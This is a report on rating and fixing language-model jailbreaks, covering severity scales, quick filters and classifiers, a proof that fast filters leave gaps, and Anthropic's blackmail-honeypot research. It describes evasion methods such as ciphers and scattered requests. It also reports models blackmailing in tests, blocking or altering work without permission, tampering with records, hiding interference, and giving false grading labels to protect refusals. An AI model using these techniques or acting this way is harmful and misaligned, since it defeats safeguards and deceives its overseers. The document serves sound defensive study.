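- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
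- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or famous it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

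Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible grounds for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something severe enough to need its own response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may combine with other unfixed findings into something materially worse. Or there may be no near-term mitigation, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and a patch will take a long time. The diagnosis affects the score most directly through this last ground, because the four axes measure what an attacker gains from an exploit, and a deep cause adds to them only if it makes the technique broader or easier to use.

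Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken an AI model into finding Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the level correspondingly high. The same jailbreak today would have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

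Scoring a jailbreak by the harm it was shown to cause is reasonable as a measure of harm, but it could mislead a developer deciding what to repair. A careful researcher may demonstrate a jailbreak on an old flaw precisely because doing so is harmless, and the low score would then reflect the researcher's caution rather than the limits of the technique. Before closing the case, someone should try the technique on harder targets in an isolated system.

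In its baseline comparison for the Fable 5 report, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration attack in the report. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the special abilities that made the underlying model dangerous.

The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports a test of whether four leading models' safeguards would block requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but testers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If assessors count what a jailbroken rival can do as already available, one company's weak safeguards will lower the severity ratings of everyone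 else's jailbreaks.

### The CNAS axes and other scales

CNAS had proposed its own four axes a week before Anthropic's draft appeared. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth but extends across fields, so a jailbreak that works for both hacking and biology ranks above one that works only for hacking. Unlocks is how dangerous the extracted content is and whether people could get it elsewhere, which resembles capability gain. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, which covers discoverability and part of ease of weaponisation.

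Depth distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one message from those that last through a conversation or a long task in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic's scale has no direct counterpart. The distinction matters when a model can carry out an attack as well as describe one. According to CNAS, the UK institute found a single-message jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. A developer that had rated only the first version would soon have needed to rate the jailbreak again.

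CNAS gives no formula for the assessment and wants government agencies to make it, partly by reproducing the attack and its variants on models from across the industry. This would also help with diagnosis, because a technique that works on many companies' models is unlikely to result from one company's mistake.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique from 0 to 10. The share of tested vendors it affects counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, and its flexibility across subjects and the danger of its output for 30% each. A technique with full marks for flexibility and danger that works on one of five vendors and one of ten models scores 6.65. That is a reasonable ranking for the industry as a whole, but the affected vendor should treat the technique as a 10.

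In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. Its criteria include capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These three closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes.

### Whether a beaten refusal is a jailbreak

When Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. According to SecurityWeek, the company accepted that people can coax a model past its own refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. But its strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model, so they keep working even when someone overcomes a refusal. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak would have to get past those classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or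 a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that the answers Fable 5 had produced contained only general, public information, and that a wider review of recent use had found that no one had successfully circumvented the classifiers for dangerous purposes.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was less impressed by Fable 5's safeguards, saying flatly in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object more generally that developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished criteria. They say developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, says developers listen but dispute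 how severe the jailbreaks are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to join the work. They also want researchers to be able to appeal a grade to an independent expert.

Anthropic's argument about harm is sound for subjects its classifiers cover, provided its account of the answers is right. Its definition of a jailbreak is harder to defend. In July, Anthropic described jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and it listed safety training among those safeguards. By that description, talking the model out of a refusal is a jailbreak of one layer, and it is a CJS-0 if the answer is already public. Labeling it a jailbreak would also keep the failure on record, which matters because anyone who later gets past the classifier will face one less barrier. Pliny also claimed to have obtained answers about psychological manipulation,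 and the model's refusal may be the main protection for subjects without a dedicated classifier.

### Choosing a response

A developer should use the severity score mainly to decide how fast to act, and the diagnosis to decide what to change. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that people are using to cripple power grids or banks. Retraining is too slow to block a jailbreak within hours, so the first response has to be something like a text filter, a changed system prompt, a disabled tool or a closed account. Flaws with the deepest causes often need such a stopgap most, because they take the longest to fix.

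| Finding | Block within hours | Deeper change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer, but only close copies of the prompt work | Yes | Not at first; retest with new variations |
| Dangerous answer, and rewordings or other forbidden requests also work | Yes | Yes |
| A filter was not running on one route | Yes, by switching it on | No, unless the attack also beats the filter |
| Hidden instructions in an email can make the model send money | Yes, by disabling payments | Yes, to the model's permissions |
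| Harmless answer, but unrelated tricks expose the same gap | No | Yes |
| Public information, and the technique fails on harder targets | No | No; test again when the model or its tools change |

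## Blocking a known jailbreak quickly

A developer who has to stop a jailbreak within hours can block prompts that match its text, warn the model about it, or train a classifier to recognise it. Any of these can stop the reported prompt, but they differ mainly in how well they stop reworded versions. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built several of these fixes and tested them on the same attacks. Newer systems have overtaken their methods, but the study is still a good place to start because it directly measured how well each fix worked on reworded attacks.

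### Five quick fixes in order of reach

The simplest fix is a filter that blocks any message identical to the reported jailbreak. A programmer can write it in minutes, and it almost never blocks an innocent message, but changing one word defeats it. It can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it, because people who share a universal jailbreak usually leave a gap for the user's own question, so the whole message is different each time. The filter therefore has to look for the fixed part alone. Such a filter can still be worth using. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that ranked jailbreaks by users' votes in 2023, and blocking the few at the top would have stopped people who were only copying them.

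A pattern describes a set of texts rather than a single text. The online shop whose bot revealed a discount code in a poem could block any message in which "poem", "verse" or "rhyme" appears within ten words of "code". This would stop many rewordings of the trick, but it would miss a request for a limerick and block a programmer who wants a poem about code. Peng and colleagues had a language model write a pattern for each known attack. Software checked that the pattern ran quickly, matched the attack and didn't match any of a set of harmless prompts. If a pattern failed, the model got the reason and tried again, up to five times.

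The developer can also add a line to the system prompt that warns the model about the trick. The model can apply the warning to rewordings that no pattern would match. But the warning is itself an instruction, and jailbreaks work by getting models to set instructions aside. It also applies to every conversation, so a warning about poems may make the bot cautious about all poems. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 literature review by a different team (Peng, Chen and colleagues), points out that system prompts can also leak. An attacker who reads the warning knows what to avoid. The *Rapid Response* version instead stored a short reminder for each known attack and added it to the end of a user's message only if the message resembled that attack.

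A classifier can learn from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. Software converts every known attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. When a message arrives, the software finds the most similar known attacks (five, in this study) and shows them to the classifier alongside the message. Adding a new attack to the collection takes seconds. The method depends on the search, though, so it may miss an attack whose disguise resembles nothing in the collection. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that refreshes its collection automatically, such as every week or month, by searching for published jailbreak datasets and choosing among them partly by popularity. The filter would pick up a new attack this way only after it appeared in a public dataset that people use.

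Retraining the classifier usually blocks the widest range of attacks. Peng and colleagues trained Llama Guard 2, an open classifier from Meta, on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then adjusted its threshold, the score above which it blocks a message, so that it would block prompts as often as before. A retrained classifier can still miss attacks unlike its examples, and it can keep some habits of the language model it was built from, such as following instructions in the messages it checks. The researchers got one kind of attack past Llama Guard 2 by including instructions on how to judge the message.

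### What the *Rapid Response* study measured

The study used six attack strategies. One had a second language model rewrite a request until it worked, and another hid the request inside a task such as completing a table. The other four were asking for a warning instead of a refusal, filling the prompt with examples of a model misbehaving, approaching the subject gradually over several messages, and putting the request in code. The target models were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind Llama Guard 2.

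In the hardest condition, the defender saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarised how the example worked and wrote 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this proliferation. The quality of the generated attacks varied. One attempt at a bomb-making request produced a question about building a device to warn a neighbourhood of emergencies, and training a filter to block questions like that could cause false positives.

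The five defences were the patterns, the reminders, the examples in the prompt, the retrained classifier and a simple statistical classifier that used only embeddings. All five had access to these generated attacks. The researchers tested each defence on new attacks that used the same six strategies, and then on variants it had not seen. In these variants, for example, the coded requests used a different code, and the gradual conversations were also encoded.

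The retrained classifier did best, cutting the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. The text patterns, built from a single example of each strategy, cut it more than 15-fold on the same strategies but lost far more of their effect on the variants. The reminders were weaker overall but sometimes did better on variants than on the original strategies, so the methods can't be strictly ranked by how well they generalize.

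Most of the retrained classifier's advantage came from the generated attacks. When it was retrained without them, attackers succeeded an average of 12% of the time across old strategies and variants. Adding all 1,000 generated attacks per strategy reduced this to about 1.3%. A developer who retrains on the reported prompt alone therefore loses most of the benefit. Using a more capable model to generate the attacks gave a smaller, inconsistent benefit.

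All the defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system did, though the retrained classifier added very few refusals. The comparison probably makes the retrained classifier look better than it is, because the harmless prompts in its training came from the same collection of real chats that the researchers used to measure refusals, while Llama Guard 2 had most likely never trained on it.

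The 15-fold figure shows that a quick fix can work beyond the exact technique, but only on close variants. The researchers chose these variants themselves and tested no defence against a seventh, unseen strategy. They also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is often the difficult part.

### Retraining as routine

Later work treats retraining as routine because filters go out of date. Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

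They then retrained the detector every week on its own past judgements, with no new human labels. This cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as having people label everything. The method works when jailbreaks change slowly, because the detector recognises this week's slightly altered versions and learns from them before next week's arrive. It can't learn this way from a completely new technique that it doesn't recognise. To catch those, the team built a second tool that separates a suspected jailbreak from its harmful question, attaches it to other known harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers. This tool missed 4.1% of jailbreaks even at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it caught some new kinds that the first detector missed. Both results assume that attackers don't know about the detector and aren't trying to beat it.

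The nearest thing to the *Rapid Response* idea in commercial use is a system at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how it updates a small classifier:

1. Staff confirm that a new kind of attack or harmful subject is getting through, and collect at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
2. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject, the harmless ones are deliberately close to the line, such as advice on avoiding gambling alongside advice on how to gamble.
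3. Software checks the labels. It keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and a sample of the rest.
4. The system trains a new classifier from the original base model on all the material collected so far.
5. It releases the new version only if that version scores well on the new threat and has not slipped much on old ones.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The remaining threat was an attack in a language with little training data. The system failed on it twice, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language too, and Sangfor then gave the problem to its staff.

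Retraining can also reduce false positives. In one test, Sangfor's original classifier blocked about 67% of harmless role-play messages. After the role-play round of retraining, the classifier blocked under 2% of them and caught slightly more of the harmful ones.

Ming and colleagues also publish F1 scores for every version of the classifier on every threat. F1 combines misses and false positives on a scale up to 100. On requests disguised in mathematical notation, the original classifier scored 58. After five rounds of retraining on other threats it scored 69, and after a round on mathematical disguises it scored 97. It also scored 92 on a published attack of the same type that it had not trained on. Each round thoroughly fixed the technique it targeted, including versions from other sources, but did little for the next one. This is a fast and well-run signature-style patch, but the company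 still has to find each new technique before it can fix it.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Another approach is to define the subjects a filter should block, whatever trick an attacker uses to ask about them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language listing permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Language models used the rules to write thousands of example conversations to train the filter. The researchers made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new training data.

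Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) through after the filter had flagged the reply. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone, and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

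*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got around this generation too, by scattering a request in harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble or by having the model disguise its answer. Anthropic responded with the merged filter that checks request and reply together. It then reduced the computation needed by running a light check on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the light check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity while it writes.

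| System | Compute (first row = 100) | Successful attacks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and filter together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A successful attack here answered more than five of eight test questions in enough detail. The savings in compute are large and convincing. The improvement in the last row's success rate is less certain, because it comes from one success in about 198,000 attempts. A system no better than the one in the row above would have had at most one success about half the time. The size of the improvement in refusal rate depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues contrast 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but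 their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the two cheapest systems. Experts outside the programme, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, did find some for the version that combines a small filter with a larger one. Sharma and colleagues had expected more testing to reveal weaknesses, and suggested using rapid response alongside their classifiers. A filter built around subjects covers more attacks than one built around known attacks, but the developer still has to patch it.

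### What false positives cost

A filter checks every message, and almost all messages are harmless, so even a tiny error rate affects many people. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests a day, that 100 of them are serious attacks, and that its filter catches 95 of those. The number of harmless requests it blocks is the number of harmless requests multiplied by the false-positive rate. The table uses the refusal rates for three of Anthropic's classifiers, which are close to false-positive rates because so little traffic is harmful:

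| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (2025 prototype) | 4,400,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.38% (later 2025 version) | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% (2026 version) | 5,000 | 1.9% |

Even with the best of these filters, about 98 of every 100 blocks would affect harmless users. A developer that closed accounts after a single block would punish harmless users almost every time.

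Wrongly blocked requests add up as narrow patches accumulate. A text pattern that wrongly matches one message in 10,000 would block 1,000 harmless requests a day on this service. Fifty such patterns, each written for a different jailbreak, could block nearly 50,000 if they matched different messages. That is more harmless requests than the later 2025 classifier would block, and the patterns would probably still miss most rewordings of the jailbreaks they target.

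An average increase in refusals can also hide a larger increase for some users. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point increase on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. They found the effect more noticeable on chemistry questions. If 2% of the requests in the example were about chemistry, and all 5,000 wrong blocks in the last row were among them, one in 40 of a chemistry student's questions would be refused.

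Anthropic accepted a much bigger drawback when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It says a narrower filter was not ready, and waiting for one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Its tests suggested the model could substantially help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Harmful and useful biology are also hard to separate. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

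The constitution behind the August update describes permitted ordinary uses in detail, such as interpreting lab results. The update cut diverted biology requests by 85%. Many of the remaining diversions are deliberate, because Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, which keeps the model out of professional drug research. A weaker model answers the blocked requests, so each false positive does less harm than an outright refusal would. Anthropic says the narrower filter still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change lets more of them through.

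### Why a weaker filter leaves gaps

Filters are attractive because they are smaller and faster than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue that this difference in computing power is itself a weakness. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no fast filter on incoming prompts can catch every harmful one. The proof has these premises:

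- The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise, they say, the developer might as well use the filter as the model.
- The filter's designers can try out prompts on the model, but the filter can't examine the model's internal workings when it is in use.
- The filter has to let through nearly all innocent prompts, and there are many different innocent prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing, however many machines they use at once.

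One kind of time-lock puzzle works by repeated squaring. The puzzle's maker chooses two prime numbers, say 7 and 11, and multiplies them to get 77. The task is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows only the number 77 has to do the squarings one after another, but the maker can use the two primes to take a shortcut. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker can replace that exponent with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and millions of squarings, the shortcut is still easy, but doing every squaring takes a long time.

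An attacker in the proof encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Programs that generate text use random digits to choose between likely next words, so the attacker can use these digits to generate a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. If it could still tell the harmful prompt from an innocent one, it would have broken the puzzle, which the last premise rules out. The filter must therefore let both through or block both, and blocking both would block innocent users.

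Filtering replies doesn't fully avoid the problem. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model, when it is hard to judge whether an answer would cause harm.

The proof shows that such models exist, but not that today's chatbots are among them. Its model is built to look for hidden messages in word choices, and Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw previously regarded as a theoretical edge case. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* reports a simpler attack on real products. Jaiden Fairoze, a researcher at Berkeley, and colleagues encoded requests with a basic cipher that the main models in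 Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok could read but their filters could not. This supports the general idea, although a developer could respond by blocking text that the filter can't read. That defence would not work against the proof's prompts, which look innocent.

Quanta concludes that there always seems to be a way around a developer's protections. That goes further than the theorem, which covers only filters that can't see inside the model. The theorem doesn't apply to Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal activity and so might detect a hidden request once the model has decoded it. However, there is no proof that the probe is secure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

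The theorem also doesn't measure how hard it is for an attacker to find a gap in a real filter. It can be very hard. The one successful attack on Anthropic's 2026 system took 30 hours to find. Disguises can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that had got past the older filters. The difference between the two disguises suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less. Still, a gap that takes an expert a week to find and halves the quality of the answers is much less dangerous than one that anyone can copy from a website.

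### When a quick block is the right choice

The case for quick blocks is strongest when people are already using a jailbreak and a deeper fix isn't ready. Piet and colleagues say that retraining a leading model is so expensive and slow that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A text filter takes minutes to write, and Sangfor's classifier takes a day to retrain, mostly without staff. These blocks limit the harm while other people look for the cause.

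Quick blocks are also easy to undo. A developer can delete a pattern or a line of the system prompt as soon as it causes trouble. Sangfor trains each version of its classifier from the base model, so it can discard a bad version without affecting the next. A developer that has changed the main model's weights can go back to the old ones, but it loses every other improvement in that update.

How much a temporary block helps depends on how the harm would happen. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response suits cases in which each failure does little damage, or in which an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer has time to notice and react. People may also try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as a swear word, before they use it for anything dangerous. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model of an attack that needs many answers. Their best attacker got detailed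 answers to about 60% of the questions. If a dangerous process took ten steps and success at each were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten would be about 0.6%. Assuming independence understates the attacker's chance, since an attacker who has found a working trick will probably use it again on the next step.

Waiting for a report before blocking a technique is a poor plan if a single answer could do serious damage. Blocking the whole subject from the start, as Anthropic did with biology, is safer, provided the developer can tolerate the false positives and is working on a narrower filter.

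A quick block should also help with the deeper fix, because the messages it catches show how people are varying the attack. In the shop's case, the owner could block the poem request that afternoon and read what else the filter caught over the next few days. If customers had moved on to songs and riddles, improving the filter's patterns would be a waste of time. The owner should take the discount code out of the system prompt and then delete the filter so that customers can ask for poems again.

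## Changing training, data or design to reach the cause

The most detailed public comparison of a narrow training fix with a deeper one is about blackmail, not jailbreaks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests, and what stopped the behavior. Nobody was trying to trick the models, but Anthropic had the same choice it would have with a jailbreak. It could train them on situations like the one that exposed the failure, or look for what had made the failure possible.

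### Why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests

In the blackmail test, the model works as an agent, meaning it carries out tasks with tools, such as reading and sending email. It reads in a fictional company's email that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can then threaten to reveal the affair. Two related tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call tests like these honeypots.

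Anthropic considered three explanations:

- Its training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded actions like blackmail.
- Other training, such as training to make the model more capable, had produced bad habits that carried over.
- Its safety training had not covered situations like these, so the model fell back on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. That text includes many science-fiction stories about badly behaved AIs.

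Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats that didn't show the model using tools as an agent. Several experiments supported this conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in the sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of the Claude character. A model trained on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before ordinary chat training misbehaved significantly less than a model given only the chat training, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to chat-based safety training also helped a little, even though the model never needed those tools.

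The evidence against the other two explanations is uneven. When the researchers gave a small model further reinforcement learning, its behaviour in the tests improved, which they took as a sign that neither explanation was right. But all the exercises in that run targeted harmlessness, so the improvement counts against the idea that training in good behaviour had rewarded blackmail and is only weak evidence about training for capability. Filling the gap might also reduce blackmail that had another cause. The gap is still the most convincing explanation, because several different ways of filling it all helped.

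### Near copies, reasons and unrelated advice

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypot tests. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This only cut the model's average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed an AI turning down almost the same opportunity to misbehave.

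They then changed how the answers were written by adding an instruction to the system prompt during generation, for example to be open about uncertainty, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the answers. These answers were more likely to explain why the harmful action was wrong, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the action. The rate fell to about 3%. Results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the improvement did not come from having more data. Increasing the data to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

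The last dataset was quite different from the tests. In its conversations, a person faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and asks for advice about whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The AI answers in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave, which is separate from the rules behind Anthropic's classifiers. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of near copies of the tests.

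| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Near copies of the tests, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near copies, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice also did better overall than the models trained on near copies. This result matters more for judging how widely the fix applies. The advice data contained no blackmail, sabotage or framing by an AI, so the model must have learned something general enough to apply to all three.

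The reason the advice data worked better is less clear than the table suggests. For the advice data, Claude drafted a dilemma, revised it, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to match the relevant part of the constitution as closely as possible. Without that final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so unrelated advice of ordinary quality barely helped. The near copies had not been rewritten in this way, so some of the advice data's advantage may come from better answers and not from being less similar to the tests. A fairer comparison would put both datasets through the same process.

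Anthropic also tried teaching the constitution more directly, by training models on documents about it and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a different experimental model, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning, and combining the methods increased it.

### Why a good test score can hide the failure

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test can reduce misbehavior on the test without fixing the underlying failure, which the test would then no longer reveal. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on near copies of the test scenarios (the other was Haiku 4.5). Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models.

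Sonnet 4.5's score also depended partly on the model recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of awareness that it was being tested. The 0% was therefore too optimistic, though this does not prove that training on near copies taught the model to recognise tests, since models can pick up that ability in other ways.

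Kutasov and colleagues still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak, because the developer wants to stop that attack and will face near copies of it. The blackmail test, by contrast, was a sample from a much wider set of possible failures, and the rest of the set mattered more than the sample.

The distinction is reasonable, but the developer first has to know that the jailbreak is narrow. If the online shop trained its bot to refuse poems about the discount code, it should also test the bot on requests in Morse and keep all Morse examples out of the training data. Anthropic now similarly keeps the blackmail tests out of training and looks for methods that improve the results anyway.

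### New failures in summer 2026

Anthropic has used the broader methods on every model released since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 itself never misbehaved in the honeypot tests, but Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that it is safe in all situations. They say their tests cover a finite set of failures and that the methods would not, for example, stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

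Lynch and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, then searched for new failures in models from six companies. They used an AI auditor to simulate workplaces and ran most scenarios 20 times per model. Several Claude models that had received the broader training behaved badly.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that it believes will stop another model from withdrawing consent to training. Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 11. Both told the team, and no Claude model hid what it had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. In another scenario, a company founder asks the agent to tidy records that show a suspicious payment to himself. Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in eight of 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in one, Sonnet 4.6 in none and DeepSeek V4 in all 20.

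The most worrying result for Claude came from a simpler task. The researchers showed models transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction, on the grounds that obeying would distress AI systems or support mass surveillance, and asked whether that model had followed its operator's instructions. The right answer was always no. Opus 4.8 wrongly answered yes in 74.4% of calls when told that a "no" would help train future models not to refuse, but in only 3.3% when told that a "yes" would. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were choosing the false answer to protect the refusals. If developers use such a model to grade training data, it could influence how they train the next one.

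A stricter definition of following instructions in the prompt removed most of these false answers. Opus 4.8 then answered correctly 92.2% of the time, even when it had information about the consequences. Claude Mythos Preview also gave far fewer false answers, but it produced no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose one. Under the original definition, some Claude models gave false answers even when the researchers added an option to decline.

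These failures show that Anthropic has not fixed agent misbehaviour in general, but they do not show that its training failed. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, often by revising them against particular models. Their published rates start with Opus 4.5, so nobody can tell from them whether Claude 4 would have done worse. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehaviour rate as high as 16%.

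Some of the new failures may be side effects of the fix. Anthropic taught its models to care about the reasons for good behaviour, and a model that strongly values refusing harmful work might give a false label to defend that refusal. This is only a possibility, because the researchers chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Running the labelling test on models trained with and without the advice data would help settle the question.

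### Safety training that affects only the first few words

The blackmail research found situations that safety training had not covered. Earlier research found that safety training could also cover too little of each answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied two families of small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma. When asked 330 harmful questions, the safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. Forcing the version without safety training to begin with a refusal reduced its share of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. A model could therefore look safe in ordinary tests after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

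To see whether safety training had done much else, they compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to each possible next token. They used a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

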